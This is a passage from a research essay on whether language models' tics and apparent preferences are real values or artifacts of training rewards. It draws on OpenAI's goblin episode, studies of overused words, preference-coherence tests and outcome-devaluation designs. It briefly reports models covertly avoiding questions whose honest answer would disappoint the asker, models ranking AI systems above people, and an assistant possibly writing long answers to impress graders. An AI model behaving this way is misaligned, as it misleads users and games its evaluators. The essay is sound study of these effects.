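Shared weights could therefore explain the parallel growth within a training run, and reused answers could explain the goblins in GPT-5.5. To stop both, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. Users noticed the instruction before OpenAI had explained it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the wording, which bans mentioning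 goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. An instruction like this can hide a habit, but it doesn't change the weights. OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without it.

### What OpenAI's account leaves unproven

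This is OpenAI's account of its own models, and nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis. The evidence for transfer is that two rates rose together during training, but another reward that did apply to ordinary prompts might also have favoured creatures. The audit makes that less likely, since the Nerdy reward stood out. To settle the question, OpenAI could train two copies of the same model, one without the Nerdy reward, and compare how often they mention goblins in ordinary answers, but it reports no such experiment.

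OpenAI also doesn't say what share of answers mentioned a goblin, how the mentions varied by subject, or why the Nerdy reward favoured creatures. Its researchers first saw the pattern clearly after GPT-5.1, and they say it may have started earlier. The account is still believable, partly because Blank and colleagues showed under controlled conditions that preference tuning can change a behaviour that rarely appears in its training data. But that experiment studied capitulation in much smaller models.

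### Overused words

Outside researchers can't inspect the rewards behind commercial models, so they have to trace other tics through open models and human raters. The most direct attempt is *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025). Juzek and Ward took the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had both the base version and the finished Instruct version of Llama 3.2 3B write the rest. They then compared how often each version used each word.

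The Instruct model used "underscore" 125 times per million words, and the base model four. "Nuanced" had the largest relative increase, from 0.6 to 51 per million, although 0.6 per million is only about one occurrence in a sample of this size. Of the 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its output than in the abstracts' real second halves.

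These two versions differ in more than preference tuning, so the researchers also tested whether people like the words. They had Llama write many versions of the same abstracts and picked 30 pairs, matched for length, in which one version contained many of the overused words and the other few. They recruited raters from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines because technology companies often recruit annotators in the Global South. In the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, raters preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

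If the answers were otherwise equal, preference tuning with β = 0.1 would turn this into odds about 2.6 times as high for the favoured style at the optimum. That could produce a habit, but it falls far short of the increase in "nuanced". When the version with more overused words included "nuanced", raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word had become conspicuous. They had seen signs of something similar with "delve" in their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). If so, raters who worked before these words became notorious may have liked them more. The experiment supports a link between raters' taste and overused words in general, but not for "nuanced", the word that increased most.

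Some tics have hardly been traced to a source. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had several models write 2,000 stories each and compared the wording with human text. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. The lists of overused phrases were similar within a model family and different between families. Either pretraining data or post-training could explain this, since related models usually share both.

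### "Not X, but Y"

Readers also complain about sentences that reject one idea to assert another. Such a sentence can be useful. If a user has replaced the processor and the computer is still slow, it helps to say that the bottleneck is not the processor but the disk. If nobody had mentioned the processor, ruling it out would add nothing.

*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to the Mandarin version of the construction, *bushi X, ershi Y*. Five commercial models used it between 2.5 and 9.2 times as densely as people did in a reference collection. The researchers examined 307 uses in context. Almost all were correct, but in 52.8% of them the context didn't call for the construction. The figure for people was 33.3%, based on only 33 uses.

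They then reordered sentences from "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X", which keeps the content, and scored both versions with five reward models. Even when a separate model had rated the two versions equal in quality, three of the five preferred the original order in 73–78% of the pairs that weren't ties. A fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth preferred the reordered version. Two commercial chat models acting as judges also preferred the original, about as strongly whether or not the context gave any reason to reject X. A bonus that ignores context like this is close to the fixed bonus *w* in the formula.

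The construction also became more common during training. In five families of open models, the supervised fine-tuned version used it more densely than the base model, and DPO raised the density again in both families that had a DPO version. In the preference data for those two families, winning answers were 15% and 27% more likely than losing ones to contain the construction. This suggests that preference tuning is one source, but supervised fine-tuning had already raised the density before preference tuning began. Peng and colleagues note that their comparison can't establish what caused the rise. Ten of the twelve open models used the construction less than people did, so their training didn't produce the overuse seen in commercial models.

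The evidence from English is less consistent. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) counted "rather than" in papers on language technology. Its rate rose from 0.13 to 0.99 per 1,000 words between 2019 and 2026, while "instead of" and "as opposed to", which have similar meanings, became rarer. When the researchers had GPT-6-sol write papers from the titles and abstracts of 2019 papers, it used "rather than" about 18 times as often as the original authors.

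They report that raters and open reward models favour the phrase, and suggest why preference tuning might lead to its overuse. A rater comparing two answers may give one of them credit for a careful "rather than". The rater never sees the same phrase for the eighth time in a long paper, or in the hundredth answer of the month, and so can't penalise the repetition. This could apply to almost any tic, including references to goblins that were charming at first.

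But Zamaraeva and colleagues found that "rather than" did not become more common in Tülu 3 8B when they ran the same writing task after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 was one of the two families in which DPO had made the Mandarin construction more common. The English result rests on short papers that mostly didn't contain the phrase, so it could have missed a small rise. Still, it suggests that a reward model scoring a phrase highly isn't enough to make every model overuse it.

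The choice of reward can change how repetitive a model becomes. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 11.5 on a measure of repeated phrases. After training with one reward scheme it scored 13.6, and after training with another it scored 7.5.

### Em dashes

The em dash is probably the best-known sign of machine writing, but it is also the one whose source researchers have the least evidence about. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, mentions that models may have learned the habit from professionally edited prose or that training may have rewarded it, but does not establish which.

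Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had twelve models write essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, and two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range. Freeburg then gave four models stricter instructions, first ruling out Markdown, the plain-text codes for headings, lists and bold text, and then ruling out em dashes as well.

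| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words, no restriction | No Markdown | No Markdown and no em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 still used about as many em dashes as the average human essay when explicitly told to use none. Freeburg argues that models pick up a habit of marking structure from Markdown in their pretraining data, and that preference tuning then strengthens it in some models. But in the only direct comparison of training stages, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the tuned version used none. The large differences between companies' models suggest that post-training matters, but they don't show which part of it. Freeburg also cites a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged adjusting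 how often em dashes appear in response to users' preferences. If OpenAI rewarded the dashes on purpose, they weren't an artifact in its models.

### A habit that nobody would call a value

Most of the habits discussed so far come with a flattering explanation, such as thoroughness or kindness. Even "rather than" has a possible purpose, since Zamaraeva and colleagues found that models use it more when told to be honest. When GPT-6-sol revised its own papers, it used "rather than" slightly less and "X, not Y" much more. Someone could take this as a sign that the model wants to draw careful distinctions and will use whatever wording does the job. (The researchers found that individual sentences seldom swapped one form for the other.)

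Few people would say that a model values goblins. Mentioning one in an answer about code serves no goal and follows from no broader principle. Yet by OpenAI's account, the habit spread from the setting where it earned a reward to settings where it didn't, and then reappeared in a model that never offered the Nerdy personality. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that arbitrary habits stay in the setting where they were learned.

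A defender of the persistence test could reply that the model values playfulness and mentions goblins only as a means to it. OpenAI doesn't report whether ordinary answers became more playful, so its data can't rule this out. But a model that valued playfulness could be playful in many other ways and would have no reason to keep mentioning the same few creatures. Even if the reply is right, the persistence of the goblins would at most be evidence of a value other than the one it seems to express.

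However, the goblin case doesn't show how often habits spread. OpenAI investigated the goblins because they had spread, and a tic that stayed within one personality might never have attracted attention. One case is enough to refute the claim that arbitrary habits always stay local, but the less strict, Bayesian version of the test requires the proportion of habits that persist. To estimate it, researchers would have to choose a set of arbitrary tics in advance, reward them in one setting, and count how many appear elsewhere.

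## Why these habits pass tests of persistence

The Bayesian version of the persistence test depends heavily on what share of arbitrary habits spread the way the goblins did, and nobody has measured that share. If an observer starts at even odds and uses the earlier figures, in which 90% of values and 10% of habits survive a change of subject, then seeing a disposition survive raises the probability that it is a value from 50% to 90%.

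The 10% figure might be right for habits that training rewarded in only one kind of conversation. But a habit rewarded on nearly every prompt might survive 90% of the time too, in which case the observer's estimate stays at 50%.

Testing more subjects helps rule out local habits, but not pervasive ones. Suppose that 50% of dispositions are values, 45% are local habits and 5% are pervasive habits. Suppose also that the tests are independent, and that values and pervasive habits survive each test 90% of the time, while local habits survive 10% of the time.

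| Tests survived | Chance it is a value | Chance it is a local habit | Chance it is a pervasive habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 1 | 83.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 90.8% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 90.9% | about 0% | 9.1% |

Two tests eliminate almost all the local habits. Further tests change very little, because values and pervasive habits pass them equally often, so the ratio of values to pervasive habits stays at 10 to 1. The 90.9% ceiling on the observer's confidence comes entirely from the starting assumption that pervasive habits are rare. If they made up 25% of dispositions, no number of tests could raise that confidence above 67%.

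*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about inferring preferences, makes the same point about scientific theories. If two theories always make the same predictions, one may be less plausible from the start, but no data will change their relative probability.

The 5% is probably too low for the dispositions people ask about, because habits that turn up everywhere, as the goblins did, are the most likely to attract attention.

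### Consistent choices

Studies of values in language models usually look for more than persistence. Mazeika and colleagues' early study of stated preferences relied heavily on coherence, finding that the models' choices fitted a single utility scale and rarely formed cycles. But a habit can also produce coherent choices.

A hypothetical model's only disposition is to favour longer answers. Each 100 words adds one unit of utility, and the model chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

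| Pair of answers | Difference in utility | Chance of choosing the longer one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 words | 1 | 73% |
| 200 and 400 words | 2 | 88% |
| 100 and 400 words | 3 | 95% |

The model is more likely to choose the longer answer in every pair, so its preferences are transitive. It also chooses most consistently between the two answers that differ most in length, as it would if it cared about length. With one choice recorded per pair, the three choices would form a cycle about 6% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips. Doubling the utility of each word would reduce the cycle rate to 0.4%. Mazeika and colleagues reported cycles in fewer than 1% of triples for the largest models, although their options were very different, so the comparison is loose.

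Any rule that gives each option a number and favours higher numbers will produce a transitive ranking. The number could be an estimate of human welfare, a word count or a count of goblin mentions. Coherence is evidence that choices follow one scale, but it doesn't show what the scale measures.

Coherence tests detect habits that depend on how the question is laid out. If a model always picks the option labelled "A" and researchers shuffle the options, its choices form cycles as often as random choices would. The tests don't detect a habit of choosing by length, because shuffling the options doesn't change their lengths.

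Fitting a utility function to a single choice requires even less. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a language model turns its logits, the scores for possible next tokens, into probabilities in a way that is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice. In that model, an agent adds random noise to the utility of each option and picks the option with the highest total. The logits correspond to the utilities, so by this definition a language model with a raised logit for "goblin" has a higher utility for that word.

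Buchanan and Foster don't treat this as proof of stable preferences, which would also require the scores to behave sensibly across prompts. To test that, they had twelve models choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the models nearly always rejected an investment that was worse in both respects. But reordering the list, or adding a third investment that was clearly worse than another option, could change how strongly a model favoured an investment. The rankings mostly held, so these effects changed the choices only when two options were close.

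The researchers also fine-tuned an open model to have particular levels of risk tolerance, and its choices closely matched the targets. Training can therefore instill orderly preferences directly, and their orderliness doesn't show whether anyone intended them.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether their results survived changes in presentation. They translated the questions from English into six other languages, introduced typos, reworded the questions, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across all these changes. This is good evidence against some habits, such as a liking for a particular English word, which wouldn't survive translation into Arabic. But a habit of choosing whichever option sounds kindest could survive all of the changes, because none of them alters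 what the options mean.

Kindness wouldn't explain every finding. Some models ranked AI systems above people, which developers presumably didn't want. But reward artifacts are unintended by definition, so the fact that nobody wanted a preference doesn't help distinguish a value from an artifact.

### Aims and flaws in pursuing them

Persistence and coherence tests try to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour. In general, behaviour alone isn't enough to determine this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, while studying how a machine might learn what people want by watching them. The proof doesn't depend on the agent being human.

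An agent can be modelled as two parts. The *reward function*, *R*, specifies how much the agent wants each action in each situation. The *planner*, *p*, turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. This behaviour is the policy, π, here a rule that gives one action for each situation. A planner and a reward function explain the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π.

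"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves in its first theorem that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to the policy. The one-step proof chooses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. An observer can therefore attribute any aim to the agent and blame the planner for every action that doesn't serve it.

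Take an assistant that gives long answers in every situation. All of these explanations fit its behaviour perfectly:

| What the assistant wants | How it turns wants into behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It writes long answers whatever it wants |
| To write long answers | It does what it most wants |
| To avoid writing long answers | It does what it least wants |
| To inform its readers | It plans well but overestimates how much detail they need |

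The first three rows are versions of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate explanations, and the fourth is closer to what a sensible observer might propose. More observation wouldn't help choose between them, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, which is more than any persistence test could show.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour. The degenerate explanations are close to this minimum because they add only a short instruction, such as "do what you most want", to a description of the behaviour. The sensible explanation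 also has to specify what readers need and how badly the assistant misjudges it.

We can't even tell from simplicity whether an agent wants something or wants to avoid it. An explanation that reverses every want, and has the planner reverse them back, predicts the same behaviour and takes only a few more lines of program. These results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. The researchers only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, and they support this with informal arguments about how intricate human biases are.

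This applies equally to people, so it is a poor argument against values in language models in particular. Yet people attribute wants and mistakes to each other all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observing behaviour.

The persistence test assumes that arbitrary habits stay local, so the planner can go wrong in particular settings but not everywhere at once. That may be a decent approximation for people, but it fails for a model trained on a reward signal with the same bias on every subject. Tests that change what a behaviour leads to, or what must be given up for it, also record only behaviour, so they need assumptions too, though they can use different ones. Evidence from outside the behaviour can also help. For example,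 OpenAI's audit of its training rewards made a habit the more likely explanation for its models' mentions of goblins, even though the word had turned up in many contexts.

### Choices that models must act on

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues required models to begin the tasks they chose and included comparisons that can rule out some simple habits.

In one experiment, 20 models chose between a shorter version of a task and one with twice as many items. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, writing numbers as Roman numerals and alphabetising words), and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms). Because a metaphor takes more words than a temperature, the researchers compared choices on tedious and creative tasks at the same output length. Models generally picked the shorter version more often when the task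 was tedious than when it was creative.

A general habit of picking the shorter option would apply to metaphors as much as temperatures, so it can't explain the difference. The gap also grew with capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the lower figure could have been chance.

The researchers call this tedium aversion, but the tedious tasks also had answers that could be wrong. Each extra conversion adds a chance of error, while an extra metaphor doesn't because it has no correct answer. A model rewarded in training only for getting everything right might therefore avoid long lists of conversions, whether or not they were tedious. Researchers could separate the two explanations by including dull tasks that are almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a word many times.

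Another experiment had models choose which of two questions to answer, and the researchers estimated how 15 features of a question affected these choices. One feature, "uncomfortable truth", was the likelihood that the person asking wouldn't welcome an honest answer. Across the 20 models, a high level of this feature lowered a question's score by 310 Elo points compared with a low level. At that gap, a model would choose the question about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar one with a low level.

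Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy". They suggest that RLHF may have taught models to please users, and that later training removed the obvious flattery but left models avoiding questions where they would have to disappoint someone. If so, this preference began as a reward artifact. The study's definition of a preference doesn't depend on purpose, so calling it a preference doesn't show whether the models are trying to spare anyone's feelings. Each model also judged for itself which features the questions had, the models agreed only moderately, and some of the choices could depend on a feature that nobody labelled.

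More capable models made more coherent choices, as in the earlier work on stated preferences. On the questions, their preferences had fewer cycles (a correlation with capability of −0.67) and were stronger (0.51).

### A pervasive habit that researchers already discount

Many of the models also favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Wang and colleagues added a term for this to the Bradley-Terry model:

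$$P(\text{choosing the first option}) = \sigma(\beta_1 - \beta_2 + \alpha)$$

Here β₁ and β₂ measure how attractive the two options are, and α measures the bias towards the first position. A negative α means a bias towards the second.

For some models, this pull was very large. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between work tasks from 44 occupations, α was 964 Elo points. If two tasks were equally attractive, it would choose the first 257 times as often as the second. It also favoured the first option when choosing between questions, by 483 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the *second* option in both experiments, by 639 points for work tasks and 263 for questions.

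Llama's habit of choosing the first option and Claude's habit of choosing the second both survived a change from short questions to long job descriptions. By the persistence test, both habits would count as values. Yet the researchers removed α, the effect of position, before reporting any preference scores. They were clearly right to do so, but not because of anything persistence shows. If swapping the order of the same two tasks changes the model's choice, the choice can't have depended only on the tasks.

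Mazeika and colleagues dealt with the same habit by averaging over both orders. They argue that models use "always pick A" to express indifference when forced to choose. For example, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000.

A simpler explanation also fits, and it doesn't require the model to be expressing anything. In the formula above, α is always present, but it determines the outcome only when the options are about equally attractive. The car and the $3,000 may have been close enough for the habit to determine the choice, while $10,000 was attractive enough to overcome it. Averaging over both orders would improve the fit under either explanation, so the improvement Mazeika and colleagues found doesn't favour theirs.

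Mathematically, the bias that researchers subtract and the preferences that they report are both numbers that help predict choices. A researcher could estimate a term for the length of each answer in the same way, but would then have to decide whether to report it as a preference or subtract it as a bias, which can't be determined from the data. The decision is easy for position, which isn't a property of the task, but harder for length and flattery, which are properties of the answer and sometimes matter to the reader.

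The position habit may also account for some of the link between capability and coherence. Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices, without removing the effect of position. When they left out the models with the strongest position biases, the correlation between capability and cycles on questions weakened from −0.67 to −0.60, and a second, rank-based measure was no longer statistically significant. On work tasks, the remaining correlation was −0.25, which could easily be chance. They still prefer the results for all the models, because choices that form cycles are incoherent whatever the cause.

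### Values that don't persist

The persistence test can also wrongly reject a real value because its expression changes. If pervasive habits survive 90% of changes but values survive only 50%, an observer who is 50% confident that a disposition is a value should become less confident, at 36%, after seeing it survive a change.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested whether language models' short and long answers were consistent. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should publicly disclose her health status, and a list of 301 values. For the short answers, a model chose between two actions. Choosing disclosure might count in favour of honesty and courage, and choosing silence in favour of privacy and independence. The researchers treated each choice as a match between two teams of values and used a rating system designed for multiplayer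 games to estimate how strongly the model favoured each value.

For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the same dilemma, starting with those that reflected the values it preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear earlier scored higher.

In five families of open models, the scores from short and long answers were only weakly correlated. Different kinds of long answer didn't agree well either, though lists of 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched lists of 5. Post-training improved overall consistency only modestly. The models were also less consistent on survey questions about topics like crime and technology than on everyday dilemmas.

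A strict reading would be that these models have no fixed values. But the two measurements may be capturing different things. Choosing an action requires a model to settle the conflict, while listing arguments allows it to begin with a consideration that it will later outweigh. Random error also makes a correlation look weaker than it is:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of measure 1} \times \text{reliability of measure 2}}$$

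A measure's reliability is roughly how consistent its results are when it is repeated. If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, even perfectly stable values would produce a correlation of only 0.5. This matters here because OLMo's long answers were noticeably inconsistent when researchers sampled them repeatedly under the same instructions. The models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

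The format of a question can also create preferences that seem to vanish when the format changes. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models rank 16 values both by comparing them directly and by choosing actions in dilemmas where they conflicted. They varied whether models had to pick a side or could answer "equal preference" or "depends".

Models chose these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of the direct comparisons when given the option. Excluding those comparisons made the stated rankings match the forced choices in the dilemmas much better, raising the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But when models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because few decisive choices remained to rank.

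Mahajan and colleagues found some agreement between abstract statements and concrete choices once they excluded weak preferences, as we would expect if a few of the preferences were real. But forcing a choice also makes an indifferent model look decisive, and whatever breaks the tie, such as the position of an option, can look like a preference. The same tie-breaking habit could therefore produce persistence across two forced-choice tests.

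A value can produce different behaviour in different contexts, even when it is measured perfectly. An assistant that values its readers' understanding should adjust the length of its answers to what they already know. An observer who tracked only length would see a disposition disappear, although the value had not changed.

### Harder changes of setting

A defender of the persistence test could reply that these problems come from weak tests. Moving from tax to poetry changes the subject but leaves much else the same, and a habit might not persist under more varied changes, especially ones researchers chose to disrupt it.

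Some of the habits already described would fail a test that varied the conditions more. In 11 of the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested, the position bias changed direction between questions and work tasks, though in several of these it was close to zero in one of the two settings. Claude Opus 4.6 used em dashes on many everyday topics but almost none once its instructions ruled out Markdown. A reward model that favours lists mainly in how-to guides should produce a habit that fades when users ask for other kinds of writing.

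Some habits would fail the test even though the reward favored them equally on every subject. A habit can look local because it started out more common in some subjects than in others, as with the tax answers and poems earlier.

The habits most likely to persist are those that raise the reward on nearly every prompt and that were already common before training. Testing a model on unusual subjects might not expose them, because a change in shared weights can affect prompts unlike any in the preference data, as probably happened with capitulation in OLMo 3. Habits can also persist despite explicit instructions, as when GPT-4.1 kept using em dashes after being told not to. Obeying such an instruction doesn't prove that the behaviour was only a habit, since an assistant with a real preference for long explanations might also give it up when a user asks for one sentence.

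The most promising adversarial changes make a behaviour useless. For example, the woman with the home office might turn out to be an accountant who needs only the current threshold. If the assistant still writes six paragraphs, that persistence is evidence against a wish to help her understand. A defender who relies on such cases therefore has to abandon the rule that whatever survives a change of setting is a value.

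## Tests that tell a habit from a held preference

Animal psychologists have a standard procedure, called *outcome devaluation*, in which they make a behaviour useless and watch whether it stops. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then paired the pellets with illness so that the rats came to dislike them. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less.

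Before the illness, nobody could tell why the rats were pressing the lever. They might have expected pellets and wanted them, or the sight of the lever might have triggered a movement that had been rewarded before. Only a rat that presses to get pellets should press less once it no longer wants them.

The rats get no pellets during the final test, because with pellets they could learn from experience that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and even a habit would fade. Rats also press less when they go unrewarded, so researchers compare this pressing with pressing for a reward the rats still want.

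In 1982, Adams found that devaluation did not reduce pressing in rats that had practised for much longer. Dickinson (1985) and many later writers took this to mean that the lever had come to trigger the pressing directly, whatever the pellets were worth, which makes the pressing a habit in the sense used here.

### Why a habit outlives its reward

Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe two kinds of learner that would behave differently in this test. A *model-based* agent keeps a map of where each action leads and a separate record of what each result is worth, and it works out what to do from both. A *model-free* agent can simply store a value for each action and correct it after each try. In a task with only one step, the correction is

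$$Q \leftarrow Q + \eta\,(r - Q)$$

where *Q* is the stored value, *r* is the reward that just arrived, and η sets how far each try moves the stored value.

Suppose both agents have learned that pressing is worth 1, and illness then lowers the value of a pellet to 0. The model-based agent combines "pressing brings a pellet" with "a pellet is worth 0" and stops pressing at once. The model-free agent still stores a value of 1 for pressing, because no feedback from the lever has corrected it. If each press delivered a worthless pellet, with η = 0.1 the stored value would drop to 0.9, then 0.81, and would be below 0.5 after seven presses. Allowing feedback during the test would therefore make the two agents harder to tell apart.

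### Habits are hard to produce in people

Researchers have had much less success inducing habits in people, at least in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to do so through long training.

In one experiment, volunteers pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the volunteers, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that side. In another experiment, volunteers pressed keys to earn M&Ms and popcorn, for either one day (about 2,100 presses on average) or three days (about 11,400). They then ate as much of one snack as they wanted. Both groups pressed less for that snack afterwards, and the extra training made no detectable difference.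 Only one earlier study had found the effect of long training in people, and two of the five experiments tried to repeat it.

In all five of De Wit and colleagues' experiments, volunteers still responded somewhat for outcomes that had lost their value, but longer training didn't make them do it more. The researchers don't conclude that people lack habits. The volunteers may have formed habits but overridden them because they were aware of what they wanted. In a second test, researchers change the rules so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test doesn't reveal habits either.

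Three problems from this research carry over to language models. A person who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit, or may just be bad at planning or unsure which response earns what. The devaluation may also have been too weak. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers can then mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Finally, a person who stops responding may still have the habit but be able to override it. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) makes the general point that one action can come from a goal, a habit or both at once.

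Habits are also only loosely linked to stored values. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people's sensitivity to devaluation rose with estimates of their model-based learning but was unrelated to estimates of their model-free learning. Some recent theories instead attribute habits to repetition alone.

Human habits can depend heavily on the setting. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, habit strength didn't predict how much stale popcorn people ate. Examples like this may be why the persistence test seems natural.

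### A proposal to test language-model agents

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes running outcome devaluation on an agent built from a language model to study compulsive behaviour. Some psychologists attribute this behaviour to excessive habit, and others to weak goal-directed control.

In the researchers' design, an agent earns rewards for responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The researchers then make an outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase. They test both copies without feedback and check whether each has learned which response earns which outcome. They also try to switch off the part of the network that links cues directly to responses.

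If excessive habit is the cause, only the copy with long training should keep responding. It should still predict accurately what each response earns, and switching off the link should make it sensitive to the outcome again. If the cause is weak goal-directed control, both copies should keep responding and predict the outcomes poorly, and switching off the link shouldn't restore sensitivity to the outcome. To switch off the link, researchers must find separate components for goals and habits inside the network, which may not exist.

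Unlike a rat, a language model has read about habits, so it might keep responding because texts describe overtrained animals doing so. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a copy of the model that gets none of the training and only reads a description of it. If that copy behaves the same way, the description alone was enough to produce the behaviour. They found no test for this in a machine trained on text among 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them.

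Schulz and Scheuber describe the devaluation experiment but don't run it, and nobody seems to have published results from running it on a language model. For a habit like writing at length, post-training has already supplied the training phase, which is much of the work. Where developers release checkpoints from several points in preference tuning, researchers could use an early checkpoint as the copy with brief training and a late one as the copy with long training.

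### Making long answers worthless

If an assistant writes long answers because it aims to inform its readers, text they never see doesn't serve that aim. In the example of the woman with the home office, a researcher could make most of a long answer useless by adding to the prompt that visitors to this help page stop reading after about 50 words.

The prompt should contain a fact rather than an order, because an order such as "answer in under 50 words" tests obedience. An assistant might obey it whether it has a habit of writing at length or a firm preference for informing people. The order is still useful for checking that the assistant can write a short answer at all.

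| What the prompt adds | An assistant with only a habit | An assistant that aims to inform the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors usually read to the end | Long answer | Length depends on what she needs to know |
| Visitors stop after 50 words | Long answer, arranged as before | Everything essential within the first 50 words |
| A display fault hides the first 50 words | Long answer, arranged as before | Nothing essential in the first 50 words |
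| Answer in under 50 words | Short answer, if it obeys | Short answer, if it obeys |

The simplest measure compares how much the fact shortens answers with how much the order does. If answers average 300 words when visitors read to the end, 285 when they stop early and 45 under the order, the fact shortens them by 15 words and the order by 255, so the fact has about 6% of the order's effect. Such an assistant can write briefly but barely responds to the reason for doing so.

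But length alone can mislead when the reader will stop after fifty words. The extra words do her no harm, so an assistant that aims to inform her has little reason to leave them out, whereas a rat that stops pressing a lever saves effort. The position of the essential point is a better measure, provided that the researcher compares it with its position in answers to readers who finish the page, since many assistants put the main point first anyway.

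An assistant could also treat the fact as an indirect instruction. People who mention that readers are impatient usually want something short, and a model can learn that pattern from text without aiming to inform anyone. The display fault distinguishes following this pattern from trying to inform readers, because an assistant that takes any mention of 50 words as a request for brevity will write a 45-word answer that nobody sees. To check that the devaluation worked, the researcher can separately show the assistant a finished answer and ask which sentences a visitor would see. If it identifies the wrong sentences, a failure to adapt may reflect confusion instead of habit.

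Even a well-run devaluation test can't distinguish a habit from a preference for the behavior itself. Somebody who hums because she enjoys humming won't stop when she learns that nobody can hear her. Similarly, an assistant that preferred writing long answers for their own sake would have no further outcome to devalue, so it would behave exactly like an assistant with a habit. An assistant might also write at length for a purpose the researcher hadn't considered, such as impressing whoever grades the answers. If it ignores the fact about readers, that is evidence against only one purpose, and researchers have to devalue other candidates one at a time.

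### Finding another means

An agent that wants a result should look for a new route when the usual one is blocked. Carvalho and colleagues predict the same of a model-based agent, which can change its plan as soon as it knows a path is closed, while an agent with stored values needs more experience to adjust.

To run this test on an assistant, a researcher could limit replies to 50 words but let it attach a file. The woman might need two pages on a complicated tax position, or she might need only the current threshold. If the assistant aims to inform her, it should put the main point in the reply and the details in an attachment in the first case, and attach nothing in the second. If it prefers to produce long text, it should attach a long file in both cases. If it only has a habit of writing long replies, it should either run into the limit or write a short reply without attaching a file.

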